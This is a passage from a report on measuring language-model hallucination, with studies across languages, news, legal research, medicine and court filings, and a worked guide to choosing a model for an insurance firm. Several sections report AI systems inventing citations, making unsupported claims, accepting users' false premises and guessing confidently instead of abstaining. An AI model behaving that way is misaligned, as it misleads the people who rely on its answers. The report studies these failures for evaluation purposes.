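Other researchers have compared languages directly, with conflicting results. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five open models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the article. They used a classifier to detect unsupported material in each answer. The table shows the share of answers with any unsupported material for three of the models.

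| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The models were given the answers, so a lack of stored facts cannot explain the pattern. Weaker command of the language could explain it, but so could errors by the classifier. Thoresen and Smart trained the classifier on false answers written by GPT-5-mini, and they warn that it may flag too many correct answers in languages with less training data. Models also split words from these languages into more pieces, and each piece is another chance for a false alarm. The classifier was about equally accurate in Danish and German, which makes the gap between those two languages more credible, but that comparison did not include Icelandic.

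*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found no apparent correlation between the share of a model's text that was hallucinated in a language and how much material exists online in that language. The researchers had models from six open families write long answers from memory in 30 languages, and used a detector to estimate how much of the text was hallucinated. Models wrote longer answers in the major languages and so produced more hallucinated text in total. The researchers corrected each estimate for the detector's known mistakes, but they had human labels for only five languages, all major. For the other 25, they relied on errors that GPT-4 had inserted.

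Abstention may explain some of the conflict. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes research in which Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest hallucination rates, probably because the models often replied "I don't know". If so, the models behaved like model A in the marine insurance example. The survey also describes a comparison of 19 languages that found more hallucinations in those with less training data. These studies are fairly good evidence that models know less in some languages, but they do not settle whether models also hallucinate more in them.

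### Analysing supplied data

Hallucination rates can be close to zero even in specialist fields if the task does not depend on memory. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DDR-Bench, in which a model explores a large database and reports what it finds. The three databases contain hospital records, readings from wearable devices with surveys of the wearers' mental health, and the financial accounts of American companies. The model receives a starting point, such as a patient's number, but no question, and decides what to look up and when to stop.

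The researchers sampled 1,850 of the models' findings and compared each with everything that the model had seen. The average hallucination rate ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next. (Liu and colleagues say that no rate exceeds 5%, but their own table has several higher ones, including 9.1% for MiniMax-M2 on the hospital records.)

These rates are much lower than HalluHard's partly because they cover something much narrower. Liu and colleagues were looking for signs that models had memorised the databases, so they counted only true statements that the model could not have derived from the data. In one common case, a model attributed a change in a company's finances to a real acquisition that the data did not mention. In another, a query returned only part of a patient's list of medicines, and the model added drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the condition.

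These rates exclude false statements about the data. In a separate analysis of 206 failures, Liu and colleagues found that 58% came from exploring too little. Many of the others came from misreading the data, such as mistaking a downward trend for an upward one, or from drawing conclusions the data did not support. Under this report's definition, many of these errors would also be hallucinations.

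Even with a broader count, models would have less reason to guess on this task than on a closed-book test, because they can run another query when they lack a figure and can choose which findings to report.

Hallucination rates were lowest on the wearable-device data, where six of the ten models had a rate of zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to have memorised links between wearable readings and survey answers. In this case, unfamiliarity seems to reduce hallucination, because a model cannot add true background facts it never learned.

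### Calibration and abstention after a shift

If a model stayed calibrated in a new domain, its confidence would fall along with its accuracy. A firm could then keep its old confidence threshold, and the model would abstain more often instead of making more errors.

Suppose the insurance firm accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence. Of these answers, 90% are right for car and home policies, but only 65% are right for ship policies. The error rate when answering has risen from 10% to 35%, although the firm has changed neither the model nor the threshold.

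Something similar may have happened to the small model that He and colleagues trained to follow confidence targets. It fell much further short of those targets on SimpleQA Verified than in the main results. The published figures are not strictly comparable, and SimpleQA Verified may be harder, but the figures suggest that a firm should not assume a threshold chosen on one kind of question will work on another.

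HalluHard's results for obscure and invented items likewise suggest that good abstention on one kind of unfamiliar question does not guarantee it on another.

All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would record a model's confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions of similar difficulty, then check whether answers given with 80% confidence were right equally often in both groups.

Tools that check a model's answers can also fail when the data differs from what they were trained on. Islam and colleagues trained a hallucination detector on errors that GPT-4 had inserted into text. They scored it from 0 to 100, combining the share of errors it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. For German, it scored 89.5 against GPT-4's record of the inserted errors but 65.0 against the errors that human annotators marked. In the other four languages with human labels, the score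 fell by 11 to 24 points. Some of the drop reflects disagreement among people about what to mark.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow domain

The insurance firm might fine-tune a model on its own documents to make it more familiar with marine insurance. This could teach the model useful facts. But if every training example gives a confident answer, even to questions the original model could not have answered, the model may also learn to answer confidently when it should abstain, including on subjects other than marine insurance.

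Some research fits this explanation. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them, so the length of training may matter as well as its content. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Lin and others that fine-tuning on human-labelled data can make a model less factual when the data contains knowledge new to it. They also cite a 2025 warning by Song and others that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

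These findings make it plausible, but do not establish, that training a model on one subject would increase hallucination in others. They concern new facts and the loss of refusals, and a model could make more errors about the new facts without its answers about medicine or history getting worse.

The firm can check its own model by asking it the same closed-book questions on unrelated subjects before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right both times, but its wrong answers rise from 15 to 30 while its abstentions fall from 25 to 10. The model still knows about as much about those subjects, but fine-tuning has made it guess more.

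## Do test results predict errors in actual use?

A model that gets 12% of test questions wrong may have a much lower or higher error rate in use. Testers often pick hard questions, while many everyday questions are easy. But users also ask questions that are difficult in ways tests leave out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday terms and often start from popular misconceptions about the law. It argues that the most likely and most worrying result is that the model accepts the mistaken premise and builds its answer on it.

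Most people also use a product rather than a bare model, and the product adds its own instructions and often a search engine. Finally, users catch some errors. Suppose the insurance firm's staff ask one model 1,000 questions, get 50 wrong answers and notice 30 of them, so the firm acts on 20. A second model gives 40 wrong answers to the same questions, but they are more convincing and staff notice only 10. The firm then acts on 30 wrong answers, so the second model does more damage despite its lower error rate.

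### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, according to DW (2025).

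The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and claims that the cited source did not support. Accuracy problems came next, at 20%. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
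|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini did far worse than the others overall, but only because of its sourcing. All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. With about 675 answers per chatbot, each figure has a margin of error of at least 3 points, so the study can't establish which was the most accurate.

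These rates may not apply to everyday questions about the news. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, the chatbots gave answers with a significant problem other than sourcing 9% of the time, compared with 48% when asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

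The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added. The EBU also cites research by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025, as they began to search the web. A closed-book test that tells models to abstain when unsure may therefore be a poor guide to how often such chatbots abstain.

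The EBU could not identify the models behind Copilot and Perplexity, so it is hard to check whether standard tests would have predicted the ranking. Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a smaller model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's new summarization leaderboard later that year. Gemini handled news sources worse than that result would suggest, but the chatbots also had to find suitable articles and link each claim to the right one.

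The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The first study used paid versions of at least three of the chatbots and the second used free ones, so the switch probably does not explain the improvement.

### Legal research

Varun Magesh and others audited commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some as free of hallucinations. In an earlier study, general-purpose models without retrieval hallucinated on at least 58% of questions about court cases. The two studies used different questions, so the gap does not measure how much retrieval helps.

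A later comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, tested ChatGPT and three specialist tools on 200 questions about US law. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* describes the difference in overall scores as relatively small, although the specialist tools led by six points on authoritativeness, or how well an answer is supported. Participation was voluntary, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and that vLex withdrew before publication. The results may therefore not represent the products many lawyers use.

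The search component can also change which model does best. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined four models with two search methods. BM25 looks for passages that share words with the question, and E5 for passages with a similar meaning. They asked 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 about a civil code in French. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

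| Law | Search method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | BM25 | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| GDPR | E5 | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| Civil code | BM25 | 15.5% | 8.3% |
| Civil code | E5 | 9.5% | 22.0% |

Most standard tests would rank GPT-5, the newer and more capable model, above GPT-4. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on both laws with BM25, but worse on both with E5. GPT-5's longer answers can't explain the reversal, because with E5 a larger share of its claims was also unsupported (5.6% on the GDPR, against 3.0% for GPT-4).

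Questions that the benchmark associates with legal experts also generally led to fewer hallucinations than those it associates with citizens or civil officers. A test written in lawyers' language could therefore make a product look safer than it would be for the public. Das and colleagues found similar trends on another 142 questions that legal experts wrote by hand. Questions with a false premise had high hallucination rates in that set, but they made up only 13 of the 317 questions in the main benchmark.

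### Medicine

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and others, the control group, without one. The models identified the relevant conditions far more often when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly than when participants used them. Participants with a model did no better than the control group.

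Some users left out details the model needed, or did not follow a correct suggestion. A standard medical test would miss both problems because it supplies all the relevant details and grades the model's answer, not the user's decision. A hallucination rate would also miss them, because both can happen even when the model says nothing false.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions provide the clearest public record of harm from hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 1,502 cases on May 29, 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by late November.

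In one Israeli case, a lawyer relied on an AI tool attached to a legal database, and at least eight citations were fictitious or irrelevant. The court rejected the request for a class action, ruled the lawyer unfit to represent the group, and fined the lawyer and the association that brought the case a total of 50,000 shekels.

The database can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The number of entries can rise because more people use AI or because courts check more carefully, even if the models are improving. The database also can't be used to compare models, because many entries list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and a popular chatbot would appear more often than a less widely used one with the same error rate.

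Models can invent citations less often while the number of court filings with invented citations grows. In a controlled test, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts, modelled on real filings that courts had flagged, to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. Over the same period, the number of court filings with invented citations kept growing.

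These rates cover only citations to cases that did not exist or had the wrong name. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that a model may also cite a real case for a point the case does not support. A free lookup tool can catch an invented case, but someone has to read the cited case to catch this error. Most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who often lack access to commercial legal databases, though more than 800 involve lawyers.

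The count may have started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by November 23. The latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

### Reweighting a test to match one's own questions

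A firm that knows what its staff ask can adjust a published test result to fit. It sorts the test questions into categories, then labels a random sample of its own questions in the same way. If s is a category's share of the firm's questions and e is the model's error rate on that category in the test, the estimated error rate in use is

s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₖeₖ.

Suppose that a test has 800 questions on regulations and 200 on policy terms, while only 20% of the insurance firm's questions concern regulations and 80% concern policy terms. Two models have these error rates:

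| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations | 10% | 16% |
| Policy terms | 12% | 4% |
| Whole test (80% regulations) | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| The firm's questions (20% regulations) | 11.6% | 6.4% |

Model A does better on the test, but the firm should expect nearly twice as many wrong answers from it as from model B. The two models would have the same expected error rate if about 57% of the firm's questions were about regulations.

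Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each question on policy terms has a weight of 4 (80% divided by 20%), and each question on regulations 0.25. The result therefore depends mostly on the 200 questions on policy terms, and the margin of error for model A grows from 1.9 points to 3.6. Model B's lead of 5.2 points is still larger than the margin of error on the difference, about 4.3 points.

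The method relies on two assumptions. One, called overlap, is that the test includes every kind of question the firm's staff ask. If they ask about ships and the test has no such questions, weighting cannot account for them. The other, called covariate shift, is that questions in the same category are equally hard for the model in the test and at the firm.

### What reweighting can miss

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, examine what happens when the second assumption fails. Reweighting can correct only for differences that the tester's software can detect in the text. It misses differences outside the text, such as who wrote it, and differences that are lost when software converts the text into numbers. If these differences affect how often the model is wrong, the estimate for the new domain will be biased and can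 be too optimistic.

At the insurance firm, the right answer to "Is a burst pipe covered?" might depend on when the customer bought the policy, which the question doesn't mention. Suppose model B gets 2% of questions about current policies wrong and 22% of those about old ones. Old policies account for 10% of the policy questions in the test, which gives the 4% in the table. If they account for half of the firm's policy questions, which the firm couldn't tell from the wording, the error rate on those questions will be 12%, and model B's overall rate will be 12.8% instead of 6.4%.

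Lin and colleagues derive a limit on how wrong the estimate can be:

worst-case error rate = estimated error rate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

In the example, the hidden variable is the age of the policy, and the five quantities have these values:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | How much the model's errors vary among questions that look alike | 0.34 |
| ν | How large and uneven the weights are | 1.80 |
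| C_Y | How much of that variation in errors the hidden variable explains | 0.079 |
| C_D | How much the weights would change if the tester could see the hidden variable | 1.32 |
| ρ | How closely the hidden variable's effects on errors and on weights go together, from 0 to 1 | 1 |

Their product is 0.064, or 6.4 points, so the worst case is 12.8%. This equals the true rate because the policy's age is the only thing missing and the test underrepresents the questions that age makes harder.

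The firm can calculate σ and ν from the test results and its own questions. It has to assume values for the other three, because they depend on something it can't observe. If it assumes their product is 0.05, about half the true value, the worst case is 9.5%, which is too low. If it assumes 0.2, the worst case is 18.6%, which might lead it to reject a good model. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by leaving out a known feature and measuring the effect. This works only if the unknown features are no more important than the known one.

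The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions, one with changes to surface details such as numbers and the other with changes to the logic of the problems. Standard reweighting, combined with a model that predicts errors, overestimated performance on both altered versions, and by more on the one with changed logic. As the researchers raised the assumed strength of the hidden variables, the worst-case estimate reached GPT-4.1's true performance. But they already knew the true performance, so the experiment does not show that a firm would have chosen the right strength in advance.

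The researchers expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training, but not the altered ones. Prior exposure could therefore be one of the hidden variables, since you can't tell from a question's text whether a model has seen it before. For the same reason, a firm that reweights a contaminated public test to match its own private questions could be too optimistic about how well the model will answer them.

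### Do tests at least rank models correctly?

Standard tests are cheaper than field studies, and anyone can repeat a public one when a new model comes out. For its field study, the EBU needed journalists from 22 broadcasters, and it published the results more than four months after collecting the answers. Defenders of standard tests can also argue that a buyer choosing between models only needs the tests to rank them correctly, even if the error rates are wrong.

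Some evidence supports using test results to predict performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents with public and private tasks. For planning, scores averaged 11.3 points lower on the private tasks, but the public and private rankings were correlated. A second kind of task had only 13 entries, too few to show whether the rankings agreed.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares how models rank when tested through an API, the connection that software uses, and through a chatbot. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.96 for both AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA, another test of factual accuracy, but only 0.07 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average over nine tests was 0.52. Many models now solve nearly all of GSM8K,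 so small differences may decide their order. The AA-Omniscience result is encouraging for buyers comparing hallucination rates, but it covers only a change of interface, not a change of questions.

Rankings are less stable when the task changes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between common-sense tests and the tasks those tests might help predict, and the top three were seldom the same. Many of the models were small and several years old, so current ones may behave differently. Das and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss, because changing only the search method reversed the order of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

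An AA-Omniscience ranking is therefore fairly good evidence about which model to choose when staff will ask factual questions without supplying documents. It is much weaker evidence about which model to use with a search tool.

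## How should these measurements decide which model to use?

A buyer first has to decide which errors matter most, then use public results to shortlist models and its own test to choose one. The insurance firm, for instance, now wants an assistant that answers staff questions from its policy wordings, claims manuals and staff handbook.

### Listing the failure modes

Engineers have a standard method for this first step, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military set it out in 1949, and carmakers later adopted it. A team lists everything that could go wrong and scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the three scores and deals with the largest products first. After a short trial of two models, the firm's table might look like this:

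| Failure mode | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Frequency, model A | Product, model A | Frequency, model B | Product, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates a policy term | 9 | 8 | 6 | 432 | 3 | 216 |
| Answers from an out-of-date document | 7 | 7 | 4 | 196 | 4 | 196 |
| Answers a question the documents don't cover | 8 | 6 | 4 | 192 | 2 | 96 |
| Fails to answer a question the documents do cover | 3 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 54 |

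Both models get the same scores for severity and difficulty of detection because these depend mainly on the firm's work, though a model with more convincing errors would need a higher score for difficulty of detection. The two models use out-of-date documents equally often because the search tool picks the documents.

Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The way the firm numbers its scale can therefore change the result. If it had labelled the frequency of out-of-date answers 5 instead of 4, model B's four failure modes would still be in the same order of frequency, but the product for out-of-date answers would rise to 245, and they would replace misstated terms as model B's biggest problem.

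Very different problems can also have the same product. Model B often fails to answer questions that the documents cover, a minor nuisance that staff notice at once, and the product for this problem is 54. A rare but ruinous error with a severity of 9, a frequency of 2 and a detection score of 3 would have the same product. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products.

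In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the product of the scores in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low "action priority", with the most weight on severity. By that table, misstating a policy term is a high priority for both models, and failing to answer a covered question is a low one. These priorities help a team decide what to test and fix first, but not which model to buy, because they leave out how many right answers each model gives.

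### Setting limits

The firm sets limits on the worst failure modes, and no candidate may exceed them. A model may give wrong answers to at most 5% of questions about claim deadlines, since one mistake can lose a claim. It may answer at most 10% of the questions that the documents don't cover, and its average response time must be 15 seconds or less.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), voluntary guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends minimum thresholds of this kind as part of a "go/no-go" decision before deployment. The firm should set its limits before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to relax them for a model it prefers.

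### Drawing up a shortlist

Because the assistant will answer from documents, the firm starts with Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding, and uses HalluHard to check for citation errors. AA-Omniscience is less relevant because it tests memory, but it shows what a model does when it lacks an answer. A low hallucination rate alone is not enough to shortlist a model, as LFM3-1.7B shows. Artificial Analysis also plots each model's net score against its average cost per task, so the firm can drop any model that costs more and scores worse than another.

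Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge but low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with tools. A model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a tool instead of guessing. But they note that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for example to interpret an acronym in the question. The firm should therefore shortlist at least one model with a low hallucination rate and at least one with more knowledge.

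Picking the most capable model is risky. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes controlled tests of a system for handling supplier invoices, in which the most capable and expensive configuration performed worst. The tests covered only one system, but they are a good reason to include a cheaper model when comparing candidates.

### Testing the shortlist

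The firm randomly picks 300 questions that staff have already sent to its help desk. Real questions contain the misspellings and mistaken assumptions that test writers tend to leave out. The firm also adds 100 questions about claim deadlines, because a random sample might contain too few to check that limit.

Another 100 questions have no available answer. The firm creates most of them by taking real questions and removing the passages that answer them. The search tool will often return something similar, such as last year's policy, and the model has to recognise that this text doesn't answer the question. If a model gives the right answer from memory, the firm still counts it as a faithfulness error, because staff would have no document to check it against. A few of the 100 questions should instead rest on a false premise, such as asking for the deadline to claim a discount the firm has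 never offered.

The last 100 questions are deliberately unfamiliar. There are 25 on ship insurance, 25 on photographed claim forms, 25 on a regulation newer than the models' training data, and 25 in Estonian. All the documents needed to answer them are available, so they don't test memory. The firm can use them to detect a large overall drop in performance, but 25 questions of each kind are too few to compare the four kinds reliably.

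Two employees write an ideal answer to each answerable question and mark the passage that supports it. The UK government used a similar method for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using guidance on the government's website. According to a public record from DSIT, the department for science and technology, the team paired users' questions with ideal answers. It also built a separate set to test whether the assistant sorts questions correctly, for example into greetings and requests for advice.

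*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists six criteria for judging the chatbot's answers, including factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and groundedness (whether the answer strictly follows the retrieved guidance). The team aimed for each change to improve at least one criterion without worsening any other. Scoring completeness separately is useful because an accurate answer can still leave out an important exception.

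The firm runs every model inside the complete assistant, with the same documents and search tool, because the invoice tests also gave it reason to test components together. It puts the same effort into each model's prompt. It develops the prompts on a separate set of questions, because tuning them on the test questions could lead it to overestimate how well a model will do on new ones.

Three models reach this stage, with the following results:

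| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions: right / wrong / abstained | 79% / 12% / 9% | 55% / 2% / 43% | 84% / 10% / 6% |
| Claim deadlines: wrong | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| No available answer: answered anyway | 4% | 1% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar questions: right / wrong / abstained | 61% / 20% / 19% | 38% / 3% / 59% | 66% / 21% / 13% |

Model C does best on everyday questions, but it answers 31 of the 100 questions that have no available answer, so the firm rejects it. The other two models are within every limit.

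### What a wrong answer costs

Model A's results on everyday questions match those of Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, while model B is an invented, more cautious model. Model A has the higher net score, 67 to 53, but the firm needs to replace that score's penalty for wrong answers with its own cost of a wrong answer.

Let L be the cost of a wrong answer and K the cost of an abstention, both measured in right answers. Per 100 questions, the two models are worth

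A: 79 − 12L − 9K

B: 55 − 2L − 43K.

A has 24 more right answers, 10 more wrong ones and 34 fewer abstentions. B is therefore the better choice when

L > (24 + 34K) / 10 = 2.4 + 3.4K.

If a right answer earns one point and an abstention loses none, B scores higher when each wrong answer loses more than 2.4 points. If each abstention loses half a point, that threshold rises to 4.1 points because B abstains so often.

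The firm estimates that a right answer saves £5 of staff time and that an abstention wastes £2.50, which makes K 0.5. A wrong answer costs £5 if someone notices it and an average of £40 if nobody does. If staff notice 60% of wrong answers, the average cost is 0.6 × £5 + 0.4 × £40 = £19, which is the value of 3.8 right answers. That is just below the threshold of 4.1, so A is the better choice, with a value of 28.9 right answers per 100 questions compared with 25.9 for B. If staff notice only half the wrong answers, the average cost rises to the value of 4.5 right answers, and B is better by 4 right answers per 100 questions.

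A's lead of 3 is also far too small to establish with 300 test questions. If the firm treats the results as separate samples, the margin of error on that lead is about 20 either way, so the two models are effectively tied at these costs.

B is the better choice for unfamiliar questions. The threshold for these is 2.5, well below the firm's 3.8, because A gives many more wrong answers. On these estimates, B would be the better choice overall if more than about 12% of the firm's traffic became this unfamiliar. But even B has a slightly negative value on such questions, so the firm would do better to send them to a person.

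The same calculation can show when to buy neither model. With K at 0.5, A is worse than no assistant on everyday questions if one wrong answer does more harm than 6.2 right answers do good. For B, the threshold is about 17 right answers.

### Limits, weighted scores or costs

The firm has applied fixed limits and then considered costs. Many buyers instead use a weighted score, in which each quality counts for a share of the total.

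Fixed limits are easy to explain and audit, and they prevent a low price or high speed from offsetting a dangerous fault. They are the best tool for harms that a buyer would not accept for any saving or can't value in money. However, they count a model just inside the limit as acceptable and one just outside as useless, even when the difference is due to chance. They also don't help a buyer choose between two models that both pass.

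A weighted score can combine qualities with no common unit, such as accuracy, speed and tone, and public bodies often need a published scoring rule that treats all bidders alike. But the weights decide the winner, and choosing them is a matter of judgement. For example, Caiioo, a company that sells a tool for routing requests between models, publishes a ranking on its page *LLM Model Benchmarks*. Visitors can use a slider to set the weight on avoiding hallucination anywhere from 0% to 100%.

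A weighted score can give accuracy too little weight, as happened when Ontario, Canada, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. According to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, the accuracy of those notes counted for only 4% of a supplier's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%. A product that got zero for accuracy could still have scored 96% overall.

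Staff later tested all 20 products on two simulated appointments. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also reports that 45% hallucinated, but says only 30% produced incomplete notes or omissions, perhaps because it uses a narrower category. Two appointments are too few to estimate how often each product makes mistakes, but they revealed problems in every product. The C.D. Howe Institute adds that the province relied heavily on suppliers' claims and did not require a live demonstration. The audit found no reported cases of harm to patients.

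A limit on invented information would have prevented this, and a heavier weight on accuracy might have. An advantage of using costs is that people can check them. A claims manager can say whether an unnoticed error costs closer to £40 or £400, but would struggle to say whether accuracy deserves a weight of 20% or 30%. But a rare disaster can dominate the average cost, and its cost is the hardest to estimate. The most defensible approach is therefore to use limits for unacceptable harms and costs for everything else. If two models then tie, a weighted score for speed, tone and price is a reasonable way to choose between them.

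### Search, human review and routing

The ranking also depends on the search system used with the models. Adding web search changed the order of models in HalluHard, and switching search methods changed it in Das and colleagues' study. A firm that makes either change needs to compare its models again.

A cautious model has the greatest advantage when another system can answer the questions it leaves. Suppose the firm had a slower search of its full archive, which answered 70% of the questions passed to it correctly and 7% incorrectly. Both models would end up with about 85 right answers per 100 questions, but A would have about 13 wrong answers and B only 5, because A would have guessed at many of the questions that B left for the search. At the firm's costs, B would be clearly better unless each extra search were very expensive. In practice, the archive search might do less well, because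 the questions B leaves may be harder than average.

Human review, by contrast, helps the bolder model. About 40% of the firm's questions concern policies and claims, where a wrong answer cancels out 8 right ones. The rest concern the staff handbook, where it cancels out only 1. If we assume for simplicity that each model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, B is much better for policies and claims, scoring 17.5 per 100 questions against −21.5 for A.

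Suppose someone checks every answer about policies and claims before staff use it and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If a caught error costs as much as an abstention, the average cost of a wrong answer falls from 8 to 2, which is below the threshold of 4.1. A becomes the better choice if each check costs less than about £1.80. If checks cost more, the firm should use B without review. Reviewers may catch fewer than 80% of wrong answers if the errors are convincing or the reviewers get used to approving answers.

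The insurance firm has no archive to search, and a check would cost it £2.50. Its best option is routing, in which software sends each question to the model that suits it. The table shows the value per 100 questions, measured in right answers.

| Arrangement | Handbook | Policies and claims | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A for everything | 62.5 | −21.5 | 28.9 |
| Model B for everything | 31.5 | 17.5 | 25.9 |
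| A for the handbook, B for policies and claims | 62.5 | 17.5 | 44.5 |

Even if the router sent 10% of each kind of question to the wrong model, the value would be about 41, far more than either model achieves alone. The firm chooses this arrangement, though it must pay for and retest two models. It also has to test the router, because a claims question that looks like a handbook question will go to the model that guesses more.

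### Retesting after each update

An update that improves a model's public scores can make it worse for a particular buyer. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than its predecessor. At the firm's average costs, an update like that would leave the firm worse off by the equivalent of about 32 right answers per 1,000 questions, even after counting the benefit of fewer abstentions.

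The firm should record the exact version of each model and, where the supplier allows it, keep using that version until a new one passes the test. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat, for example, gives the full identifier of the Claude Sonnet 4 version in use. The firm should also repeat the test after any change to the prompt, the search tool or the document collection, because each can change the error rate even when the model stays the same.

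A full test takes time, so the firm can run a short test made up of past failures after every small change and save the full test for new models. It should also replace some of the everyday questions every few months as staff start asking about other things. Between tests, it needs to monitor real traffic. For example, the Government Digital Service automatically flags possible safety and quality problems in GOV.UK Chat for people to review.

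### How two public bodies chose

The Government Digital Service chose the model for GOV.UK Chat that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable response time. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, explained this in a reply to a reader's comment on its post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), adding that the team had tested a range of models, including open-source ones. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the assistant first used the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. The team gives no scores for the models it rejected, so outsiders can't judge how close the choice was.

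The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service credits the rise to its own data scientists and to better models. The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, then of every 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get no answer. Many of the inaccurate answers cover only part of the question, which is usually less harmful than a false statement. The average response takes 10.7 seconds, and users in a trial were more satisfied when the team simulated faster responses.

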